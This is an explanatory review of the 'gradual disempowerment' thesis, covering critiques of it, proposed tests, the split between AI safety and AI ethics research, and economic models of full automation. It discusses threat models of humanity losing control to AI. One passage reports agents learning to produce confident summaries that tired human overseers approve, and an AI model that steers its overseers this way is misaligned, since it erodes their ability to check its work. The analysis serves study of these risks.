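Kulveit goes further and claims that many able researchers avoid the argument without refuting it. He describes a "flinch", in which people change the subject to a familiar danger or to a detail such as whether machines will ever give better massages. This is his own account of about a year and a half of conversations. His co-authors have not endorsed it, although some had noticed similar patterns, and he says he doesn't really know what is going on. He doesn't say how many conversations he had or how to tell a flinch from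 a considered judgment that another danger matters more. For example, a researcher who calls the thesis a version of Christiano's 2019 scenario may be avoiding it, or may have understood it and found the comparison accurate.

The other pattern, which Kulveit calls a "shell game", is easier to assess because it concerns the argument itself. When he says that automation will weaken workers, people answer that the state will redistribute income. When he says that the state may stop needing its citizens, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three safeguards may depend on people being useful. Suppose, for illustration, that each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they always fail together because of a single cause, the chance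 is 20%.

One of the paper's authors made a similar complaint about Davidson's notes, which discuss the economy, the state and culture one at a time. The author wrote that Davidson seemed to expect the economy and culture to keep each other favourable to people, but that each could easily make the other less favourable. Davidson replied that all three start out serving people fairly well and that the paper had not made clear to him why they would not help keep one another that way, though he did not think they were guaranteed to.

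## Is the thesis clear enough to be tested?

Davidson and other readers have struggled to see how the parts of the thesis support one another. Some of the confusion is about terminology, because researchers were already arguing over what "structural risk" means before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Another worry is that the thesis is hard to test, since a slow process with no set date can look compatible with almost anything that happens.

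### What counts as structural

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected to sorting existential risks into accidents and misuse, two years before he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In his view, "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when the people responsible knew about the danger and did too little. He also thought that people who lack the idea of structural risk will hear a warning about AI and picture either a conscious machine going rogue or a dull software fault.

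John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that engineers already use "accident" for an obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, because it suggests no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he still worried that people would think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

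Steven Byrnes defended the distinction as useful for newcomers, who tend to assume that anyone warning about AI killing people means that somebody would want it to. He suggested that "accident" could cover anything that the people who started the system did not specifically intend. Krueger answered that this still assumes a single system that somebody starts. Gradual disempowerment does not begin that way. The owner of Hammer Co. meant to buy the machines and could foresee the redundancies, but never wanted anyone to lose political influence. Under Byrnes's definition, both that loss and a crash caused by faulty code are accidents, although they require completely different evidence.

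In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone tried to clear up the confusion by recommending that people treat structure as a way of looking at any risk. For example, someone who wanted to prevent avalanches might look at how steep the hiking trails are, because stopping every hiker who could set one off is probably hopeless. If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural or how much priority "structural risk" deserves. They suggested asking how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. For the Uber crash, one could compare better training for engineers with a rule requiring every company to keep its cars' emergency braking systems switched on.

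Clarke later became more sceptical of the label, writing in a comment under the post that it mostly adds confusing abstraction. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or bad incentives, often all at once, and he found it unclear what would make a risk "mostly" one of them. A reader noted that the law has a finer scale, from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. But that scale applies to people's conduct, so it might fit the Uber engineers but would not cover the competition they faced.

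Gradual disempowerment suffers less from these blurred edges, because it predicts a particular outcome and could be precise even if the wider category isn't.

### Gaps in the story

Some readers have found that prediction hard to pin down too. When Douglas proposed more work on AI that complements people, a commenter asked how making workers more productive for a while would help if full automation followed anyway. The commenter was almost certainly Greenblatt, who repeats the objection in his own post. He added that he couldn't keep a model of gradual disempowerment in his head that both made sense to him and matched the paper, and that he might be missing something. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues similarly said they could fill individual holes in the story, such as what happened to the shareholders, but not all of them at once.

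Douglas concedes that the paper did not perfectly explain the parts of the problem that go beyond competition, which he says are hard to explain. One of his examples is a drug that strengthens a single craving, which can make people destroy themselves even though no competitor gains from it. He also thinks society already contains patterns of behaviour that tend to gain influence without anyone planning it. These other mechanisms make the thesis richer but harder to refute, because a defender could point to one of them if competition turned out to be weak.

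In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson sets three conditions for gradual disempowerment to count as a distinct risk. It should not depend crucially on misaligned AI, it should disempower everyone and not just most people, and it should be about as plausible as an AI takeover or a coup. He had not heard a version that met all three, so he regards gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at other risks. Evidence that ordinary citizens were losing influence would not meet his objection, because they would also lose influence if power became concentrated in a few people. A test would have to look at the most powerful people, for example at whether presidents and chief executives can still overrule their AI systems without giving up more than they are willing to.

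Davidson also asks for concrete cases in which companies or states would have strong incentives to do something that harms people, such as causing heavy emissions or ending food production, and for some analysis of how strong those incentives would be. This is reasonable, and people could begin now by comparing what a data centre and a wheat farm can each afford to pay for the same land and electricity. They could then estimate how rich the data centre's customers would have to become before food production suffered.

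### Four claims that can fail separately

Even a clear thesis could be impossible to refute. If incomes rise for the next ten years and elections go on as usual, a defender could answer that relative disempowerment is compatible with rising incomes, and that people can keep legal power after losing real influence. Falling incomes would also fit the thesis. Dividing it into claims that each rule out some outcome would make it testable.

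The dates in the table are suggestions. Each depends on when AI becomes capable enough or when an institution starts using it.

| Claim | What would count against it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people in most work | AI can do most office tasks more cheaply than people, yet labour's share of American output stays near 60% | About five years after AI reaches that level |
| Replacement lowers people's influence | Citizens can overturn decisions as often and as quickly at agencies that automated as at similar agencies that did not | Two to five years after an agency automates |
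| Losses in one system spread to others | Voters keep or gain influence over policy in the places where paid work has declined most | After three or four elections, or 10 to 15 years |
| The loss cannot be reversed | People regain the influence they lost | At any time, but no date can prove the claim right |

The first claim is conditional on AI progress, so slow progress would postpone the test without refuting the claim. A supporter should therefore state which tasks AI must be able to do, and at what price, before the five years begin. A fall in labour's share of income would not by itself confirm the claim, since monopolies or a move of factories abroad could also cause it. Comparing firms that adopt AI early with similar firms that adopt it late would help separate AI's effect from these other causes.

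Replacing people in a task may also leave their jobs intact. If AI translates 90% of each text at a translation agency, but lower prices bring in ten times as much text, the agency needs as many translators as before (10 × 10% = 100%).

The main difficulty in testing the second claim is deciding what counts as influence. Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI may be better than they are at getting them what they want. The share of decisions made by AI is therefore a poor measure of people's influence. A more useful standard, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, is whether people can in practice shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. At a benefits office, for example, researchers could record how many appeals succeed, how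 long they take, and whether decisions change when a minister changes the rules.

Testing the thesis requires a baseline for how much control people have now. One critic noted that even today, a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably get a particular company to switch off a data centre, because of legal protections. If that were still true in 2035, it would not be evidence about the effect of AI.

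Some groups also seem to have influence that does not depend on their work. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, but political parties still compete for their votes. This counts against a simple version of the second claim, in which people lose influence as soon as the economy no longer depends on their work. It is weaker evidence against the full thesis, because pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else's work and taxes.

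### What history can add

The third claim will take longest to test directly, so for now researchers have to rely on history and models. The historical evidence is mixed. Farmers are a small part of the workforce in most rich countries and still win generous subsidies, so a group can lose most of its economic weight and keep a good deal of political power. But the East India Company, one of the cases Douglas wants people to study, suggests that political power can follow economic power. It began as a trading business and came to govern much of India, though it needed an army to do so.

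Douglas also lists the decline of the British aristocracy, where the order of events is less clear. Falling farm prices cut landowners' rents from the 1870s, and the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws in 1911, which suggests that an economic loss spread to politics over about forty years. But Parliament had begun to extend the vote in 1832, when land was still profitable, so political change may have come first. A historian could try to settle the order in this case, but estimating how often losses spread would require many such cases, including groups that lost wealth and kept power.

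Models can show how strong the links between the economy, the state and culture would have to be for a small loss to become a large one, but somebody still has to measure the real links.

### Low influence and permanent loss

The fourth claim makes gradual disempowerment an existential risk, and it is the hardest to test. The Sienickis' scale for current influence cannot show whether a loss is permanent, so they add a second quantity. In simplified notation, it is

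Q = P(people keep or regain meaningful influence | the harmful process occurs),

so that 1 − Q is the probability of permanent loss. Current influence and Q can move separately. In 1942, under German occupation, the Dutch had almost no say over their government, but by 1946 they were voting in free elections. Their influence was low and their loss was temporary. A country could also be in the opposite position, with working elections today but nobody left who could collect taxes or run the power grid without one supplier's AI. Its current influence would look healthy while Q was falling.

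Researchers cannot prove that a loss of influence is permanent just by waiting. If people have not regained their influence by 2060, researchers can report that, but to call the loss permanent, they would also need to explain why people will have no realistic way to regain it. A recovery would refute the claim of permanence for that case.

The distinction also affects forecasts. Some forecasters estimate existential risk by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that humanity never recovers from it. With made-up figures of 10% and 20%, the risk is 2%. But gradual disempowerment may not involve a catastrophe at all, so the Sienickis add a second term for permanent losses that happen without one. If that term were 3%, the total would be 5%. A perfect record of predicting catastrophes would not show that the 3% was missing.

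The Sienickis suggest studying narrower probabilities instead: that people detect a specified danger while they can still respond, that they then manage to intervene, and that they can restore essential functions after a disruption. A hospital could switch off its scheduling AI for one day a year and record how long staff take to get the service running normally. If the time grows every year, going back to working without the AI is becoming harder. But success at one hospital would be weak evidence that a whole country could do the same, because one hospital can borrow experienced staff from its neighbours, which is no longer possible once all of them have automated.

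The Sienickis also warn that recovery rates can mislead. Suppose ten agencies hand decisions to AI and regret it, and eight of them later take the decisions back. A safeguard that would have prevented seven of these mistakes, six reversible and one permanent, would have left three, two of them reversible. The recovery rate would have been 67% instead of 80%, even though permanent losses would have halved from two to one. Researchers should therefore report the number of permanent losses as well as the recovery rate.

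Researchers can begin testing the first claim now by comparing firms, and they can already test the second one institution at a time. Tests of the third must rely on history and models until there are at least ten years of data. For the fourth, drills can test particular ways of reversing disempowerment, but only theory can address whether all of them would become unavailable.

What the early tests could achieve depends on how the claims combine. Suppose the first has an 80% chance of being true, and the others have chances of 50%, 50% and 30% if the ones before them hold. The chance that all four are true is then

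0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6%.

Confirming the first two claims beyond doubt would raise the total probability to only 15%. Evidence that cut the second claim's probability from 50% to 5% would lower the total to 0.6%. Tests that are possible now could therefore do much more to weaken the thesis than to establish it.

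## Does it repeat what AI ethics and social science already study?

People who study labour and organisations routinely compare firms that automate with firms that don't, or record how a benefits office handles appeals. They were writing about automation, surveillance and the power of technology companies long before anyone used the term "gradual disempowerment". A critic could say that AI safety researchers have rediscovered an old subject, given it a more frightening name and failed to credit the people who studied it first.

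### What is old and what is new

The worry about lost skills dates back to at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

Research on platform power also predates work on structural AI risk. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) traces some of this history, including Nick Srnicek's 2017 book *Platform Capitalism*, which described how digital platforms profit by becoming indispensable intermediaries and capturing their users' data. *Digital Labor* (2025), a review of research on the low-paid workers AI systems rely on, found that power imbalances between workers and employers were a recurring theme. Boston Review's *Between Dystopia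 and Utopia* presents AI at work as a return to the factory practices of the early twentieth century, with closer monitoring of workers' bodies.

It is harder to say how often AI safety researchers fail to cite this work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* does cite older research, including a 1988 sociological review of how organisations learn.

The older research mostly concerns people whom employers treat badly but still need. According to Boston Review, millions of people tag, correct and edit the output of supposedly automated services. If they organise, their employers have to negotiate with them. The former staff of Hammer Co. have no work to withhold, so remedies for exploitation, such as stronger unions, may do little for them.

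In 2015 Srnicek and Alex Williams already proposed a shorter working week, a universal basic income and democratic control of productive technologies in response to near-total automation. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason to doubt that people could still win such reforms once nobody needed their work. They also add that the economy, the state and culture could fail people together, and that the resulting loss of influence could be permanent. These additions are the most original part of the thesis but also the hardest to test, and the questions that researchers can study now overlap most with older work.

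### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks neglecting social science has made the scenarios less plausible. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of AI harms that accumulate until society collapses. He credits both with bringing the economy, politics and culture into the study of existential risk, but considers them technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as the main force in history and people as merely adjusting to it.

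Jedlička's most specific complaint is that the two scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback loops, which speed a change up, and no balancing loops, which limit it. A reinforcing loop forms when automated firms lobby for more automation. A balancing loop forms when redundancies anger voters and they elect a government that restricts AI.

That is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and taxes on AI, though they expect competition to weaken these limits. Jedlička himself notes that they briefly consider revolt and assume an AI-enhanced security force would contain it. His better point is that they judged resistance weak without drawing much on what historians and sociologists know about collective action.

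One of his examples, the Swing Riots, illustrates several of the mechanisms he thinks are missing. In 1830, farm labourers in southern England began smashing the threshing machines that were taking away much of their winter work.

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they think a technology means for them. The labourers also suffered from low wages and meagre poor relief, but a machine was something they could blame and break.
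- **Mobilisation and countermobilisation.** Threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing" gave scattered villages a common cause. The authorities responded by hanging 19 people and transporting nearly 500 to Australia.
- **Divergence between places.** Farmers in northern England and Scotland used threshing machines too, but there was more other work there and far less unrest.
- **Expectations.** Some farmers dismantled their own machines before any crowd arrived.

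Jedlička puts the most weight on expectations. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, people who expect a breakthrough in AI may change its course before it happens. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. A warning about gradual disempowerment could prevent what it predicts by alarming voters, or help cause it by convincing companies they must automate first. This also makes the thesis harder to test, because if governments heed the warning and people keep their influence, nobody will know for certain whether the thesis was wrong or the warning worked.

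Some of Jedlička's mechanisms do not count against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Path dependence could make an early dependence on AI harder to undo, much as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 permanently settled a contest between incompatible railways. Jedlička also expects some people to become attached to AI companions, while others feel that AI limits their freedom and rebel. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals". The loyalists would speed up the drift towards disempowerment.

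### Does resistance stop the drift or only delay it?

The Swing rioters delayed machine threshing in parts of southern England, where farmers were slow to bring the machines back, but it was normal by the end of the century. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* cites competition, the usual reason to expect the same with AI.

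Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won contractual limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better at organising than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals. But the writers won while the studios still needed scripts from people, and automation could remove that kind of leverage.

A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Let x be the share of work that AI has taken over. Suppose resistance grows with x, because more people have a grievance, and also with 1 − x, because people who still have work can withhold it. Then

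R = k × x × (1 − x),

where R is how far resistance pushes x down each year and k reflects how well people organise. With made-up figures, let competition raise x by 4 percentage points a year, and let k be 20 points a year. Resistance reaches 4 points when AI does about 28% of the work, and the drift stops there. If competition adds 6 points a year instead, resistance never catches up, because it peaks at 5 points when AI does half the work. AI still takes over everything, but it needs about 51 years rather than 17.

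Speed also matters in the model, because even in the first case, a sudden advance that took AI's share of the work past about 72% would leave people too weak to bring that share back down. The model leaves out votes, which people may keep after losing their jobs, and nobody has measured k. But it suggests that Jedlička's examples of resistance can't settle the question without an estimate of how quickly people lose leverage as they lose work.

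Jedlička's paper gives good reasons to expect conflict and different outcomes in different countries, but not to expect that people will win, and he doesn't claim to have shown that they will. He says that suppressing a revolt might entrench the existing order for decades or permanently, and that past societies' success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee that later ones will. His historical cases are meant as illustrations, and he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios.

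### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

AI safety researchers may overlook older work partly because they rarely collaborate with people in AI ethics, which studies harms such as unfair decisions and exploitative labour. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyses 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and reports that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

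They also measured how often chains of co-authors linked safety researchers to ethics researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with an expected 21.5% if the "safety" and "ethics" labels were assigned at random. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, so the links depend on few people.

These numbers show a real separation, but a weaker one than the 83.1% suggests. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Their keyword method also classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, which is some evidence against two closed camps. They left out journals and preprints, and co-authorship data don't show whether researchers read one another's work.

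Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. They had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, and it rated 95.4% as disengaged. About 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics, and 75% of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separate agendas can lead researchers to reinvent each other's concepts without citing them.

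Most disengaged papers probably leave out the other field because it has little bearing on their topic, such as improving an image classifier. The ratings are also uncertain, because when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, their ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings, so the final check was not fully independent.

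Only 163 papers substantially engaged with the other field or combined its ideas with their own, and six of those dealt with the possibility that individually safe AI systems may be unsafe together. This was the rarest of the 15 themes, although it is close to the centre of structural risk.

### Joint work and deliberate friction

Some researchers already combine the two traditions. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) draws on earlier work on fairness and accountability to propose testing AI at three levels. For misinformation, a researcher might test whether a model produces false claims, whether people who use it believe them, and then whether trust in the news changes across a country. Gradual disempowerment would appear mainly at the third level, where effects may emerge only after many people have adopted a system. Kasirzadeh's scenario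 also combines the traditions, using complex-systems research to connect familiar harms such as surveillance with existential risk.

Mitchell and colleagues use research on automation to address the loss of human control. They mainly argue that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities a person needs to oversee it. Agents act faster than people can follow, so users start clicking "approve" out of habit and lose practice at the task itself. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept.

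Mitchell told CBS News that some friction is useful because it draws people's attention to critical issues they might overlook. Technology companies usually try to remove anything that slows a user down, but a benefits office could have a caseworker record her own decision before seeing the AI's, or let her choose not to see the AI's. Before stopping a family's payments, the system could ask her what evidence would change her mind and show her several options instead of one recommendation. Managers could also plant errors to see whether staff catch them, rotate people between tasks, and have everyone regularly handle some cases without AI.

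Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. They accept that better explanations would help, but a tired overseer may not read them, and wrong ones can mislead.

The proposal is still a position paper with no experiment of its own. Its authors acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and they warn that employers could misuse records of how carefully staff check AI. Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT, similarly argues in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* for building "positive friction" into AI platforms.

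Competition is the larger problem, as it was for the boards in Critch's example. Companies would keep friction only where mistakes harm them more than the delay does, or where a rule binds every company. Friction may preserve people's ability to oversee AI without giving anyone a reason to keep them in that role.

### What a shared project would need

Several disciplines could contribute to a study of an AI system in one benefits office. Machine-learning researchers would test what the system does when its instructions conflict. Human-factors specialists would measure whether caseworkers still notice its errors. Sociologists would record whether claimants organise against bad decisions, and historians would look for earlier cases in which officials lost a skill and later recovered it. Economists would estimate what it costs to keep people in the process. Political philosophers would have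 to define what counts as influence. The approach in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto* (Mühlhoff, 2025) would add an analysis of who gains power and profit from the system.

Ethnographers, who spend long periods watching people work, could find out what oversight means in practice. Passi and Singh (2026) did this kind of fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy*. They distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering the agent while it works. An official record marked only "human approved" would not show which of these took place.

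*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that some researchers use "disempowerment" for much the same thing that others call "loss of control". A literature search for only one of these terms could therefore miss much of the relevant work.

Researchers in the two fields also publish in different places and have different reviewers. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference tracks with panels from both fields, and tests that require a model to be both fair and hard to manipulate. Funding may deepen the division, but neither study measured its effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some funders reward confrontation more than cooperation, and propose looking for "funding-neutral" places to work together.

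Distrust is probably harder to fix. Some AI ethics researchers think talk of future catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI is harming now, and some engineers think calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. Outright rejection of the other field's approach was rare, but more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%).

AI ethics has also faced a version of Jedlička's complaint. Tafani (2022), in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, argued that talk of "AI ethics" helps technology companies turn political conflicts into technical problems for specialists. To bring conflict back into the scenarios, researchers would therefore need to work with people who study strikes, protest movements and revolutions, as well as citing more AI ethics.

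## What do economists and political economists investigate?

Economists and political economists investigate what people would earn once AI could do nearly all work, and whether governments and companies would still have reasons to look after them. Both questions bear directly on gradual disempowerment because people lose bargaining power when their work is no longer needed. A strike, for example, puts pressure on an employer only while the employer loses money without the strikers. Growth economists have formal models of earnings under full automation. Research on the second question relies more on history, especially that of countries that depend on oil revenue.

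### What people would earn

Kulveit and colleagues take part of their economic argument from Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote in 2018 about "worker-replacing" technology. In their simplest model, output is

Y = F(K, H + M),

where K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human work and M is machine work. Adding H to M means that a business can freely swap one for the other. When machine work first arrives, wages fall because labour of both kinds is plentiful, and the owners of capital gain. Their high returns then attract investment. If capital eventually catches up with the growth in H + M, wages return to where they started, although workers now earn a much smaller share of a much larger total.

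Land can prevent this recovery, because nobody can build more of it. As machine work grows, businesses bid against one another for sites, landowners collect more of the income, and a worker's pay buys less. A government could tax those rents without reducing the amount of land, so in principle it could fully compensate the workers.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task a human can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, technology steadily raises the limit of what machines can do. The tasks complement one another, so doing one very well is of little use if another goes undone.

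At first people benefit. Machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, and their contribution becomes more valuable because everything else is abundant. Let p be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, and suppose that a machine does as much as a worker. Labour stays scarce as long as

p < K / (K + L).

With 300 machines and 100 workers, the limit is 75%. Above that, some people have to work on tasks that machines can also do, and no company will pay a person more for those tasks than it pays to use a machine.

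The table applies this to made-up numbers, with tasks that are fairly poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one-half). Output Y satisfies 1/Y = p²/K + (1 − p)²/L up to the limit and equals K + L beyond it.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Workers | Output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 (idle) | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
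| 25% | 300 | 100 | 171 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 300 | 100 | 300 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 300 | 100 | 400 | 1.00 | 25% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 10% |
| All | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1% |

Wages more than double and then fall back, while output keeps growing. After full automation, extra machines raise output but leave the wage at 1.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) explains why the wage stops falling. Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Suppose replacing Hammer Co.'s bookkeeper for a day takes ten units of computing power, at $20 each. No company will pay her more than $200 a day. Her pay can't stay much below $200 either, because companies would save money by hiring bookkeepers and renting fewer computers,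 and would compete for her until the saving disappeared.

Her wage therefore stays positive as long as computing power has a price. It keeps a price because every unit can produce something, and a company that gives one up loses that output. But the number of workers doesn't grow with the number of computers, so total wages level off while total output goes on rising. If C is the computing power needed to replace everybody's work and Q is the computing power of all the machines, labour's share of income is at most

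C / (Q + C),

which approaches zero as Q grows. In the last row of the table, C is 100 and Q is 9,900, so the share is 1%.

Better software lowers the bookkeeper's wage if AI improves faster at bookkeeping than at other work. If AI instead became twice as efficient at everything, her work would take five units instead of ten, but each unit would produce twice as much and cost twice as much, so her wage need not fall.

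The limit could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity, so computing power would have to grow by that factor before the formula implied a labour share below one-half. If computing power doubled every year, that would take about 16 years. The estimate for computers is a few years old, and nobody knows whether replacing a person's work takes as much computing power as a brain has.

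Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because people could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them there would raise the economy's output, which can't happen in a competitive market that already uses everyone efficiently.

The table is consistent with Restrepo's result, since the final wage of 1 equals the wage with no automation, but it is less than half of the 2.25 that workers earned midway. When Korinek and Suh write that wages "collapse", they mean a fall from a level that earlier automation had helped to raise, so both results can be true. The fall from the peak is probably the more relevant comparison, because today's workers already benefit from a great deal of automation.

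The argument about the zone also fails if the people in it need land or other scarce resources, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages and such resources would rise in any case, but people who rent their homes could still end up worse off.

### Tasks that stay with people

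The results change if machines can't do some essential tasks. If automation stops at 80%, the wage with 300 machines is still 1, because 80% is past the limit. If investors build 1,600 machines instead, the wage rises to 6.25 and workers receive half of all income. However many more they build, output can't exceed 2,500, because only 100 workers are available for the remaining fifth of the tasks, and almost all the income eventually goes to those workers. They would have great leverage, and the first step of the gradual disempowerment argument would fail.

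Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period and never finish, so wages and output rise together forever. In two other scenarios, all tasks are automated, after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Output grows about ten times faster than in business as usual, but wages collapse before automation is complete. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the results, the collapse comes in year 3 of the five-year scenario. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation (of office work, for example) lowers wages, but many tasks that are hard to automate remain, and wages recover once enough capital has accumulated. The scenarios differ in how many tasks are hard for machines and how hard those tasks are, which Korinek and Suh assumed rather than measured.

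Restrepo expects every essential task to be automated eventually. He calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue without more of it, and gives energy production, food and national security as possible examples. If such work stayed scarce in a growing economy, its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile, however much computing power that took. People might keep doing work that he calls supplementary, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and customer support. But the pay for this work is limited, because companies would automate it too if wages rose far enough.

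Restrepo questions the objection that a therapist's human touch can't be automated. He asks whether patients would still insist on a human if the alternative were a tireless team of superhuman experts who knew them perfectly. He allows that such a system might be too expensive to be practical, in which case therapists could keep their jobs.

A society could also reserve some jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also help workers considerably, but society gives up a growing amount of output. A law that reserves jobs removes Restrepo's ceiling only as long as a government wants to enforce it.

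### Whether those in power would still need people

The wage models also indicate how much a strike would reduce output. When machines can do half the tasks in the table, a strike by all 100 workers brings output to zero, because nobody does the other half. In the last row, the same strike reduces output by 1%. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

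Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power. Schools illustrate the first reason. If spending $100 on a child's education raises her later earnings by $500, and the state takes 30% in tax, it gets $150 back. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $200, the state gets only $60 and loses money on every pupil. Drago and Laine argue that parents' insistence on human teachers doesn't matter if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools.

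That is too strong for a democracy, where governments have a reason to fund schools because parents vote. Much therefore depends on why people have the vote and what would let them keep it.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to make their promises to the poor believable. Rulers can offer money to a crowd that threatens revolution, but they may stop paying once the crowd goes home. For example, if rulers promise the poor 10 units a year but pay only when a revolt is possible, which is one year in five, the offer is worth 2 a year on average. If the poor expect a revolution to gain them 5 a year, they will refuse. The vote lets them set taxes in the quiet years too, so it might be worth 8 a year to them, and they would accept it. Oddly, this implies that rulers have less need to grant the vote to people who can always threaten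 them, because the constant threat makes rulers keep their promises.

If this theory is right, automated police and soldiers would weaken people's position more directly than automated factories. But the theory is mainly about why elites grant rights to people who lack them. People in today's democracies already have the vote, so a government would have to take it away or make it meaningless while citizens could still resist.

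David Duvenaud gave a different explanation in his interview with Wiblin, calling liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. Drago and Laine cite a much older case of military need. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power became less centralised and economic inequality fell.

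The two explanations differ on when the danger arrives. If rulers respond mainly to the threat of revolt, the danger arrives when machines can do the work of police and soldiers. It could arrive earlier if rulers respond mainly to competition between states, at the point when an educated population no longer gives a country an advantage.

### How far the comparison with oil states holds

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call a state that lives off income from such resources a rentier state. It needs roads to the oil wells and workers to run the wells, but it gains little by educating everyone else. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, yet in 2024 almost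 three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

Outcomes vary widely, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s and had resource income of just over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. A single autocrat ruled each throughout. By 2010, Oman had cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea had fallen only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt, which supports Acemoglu and Robinson's emphasis on threats.

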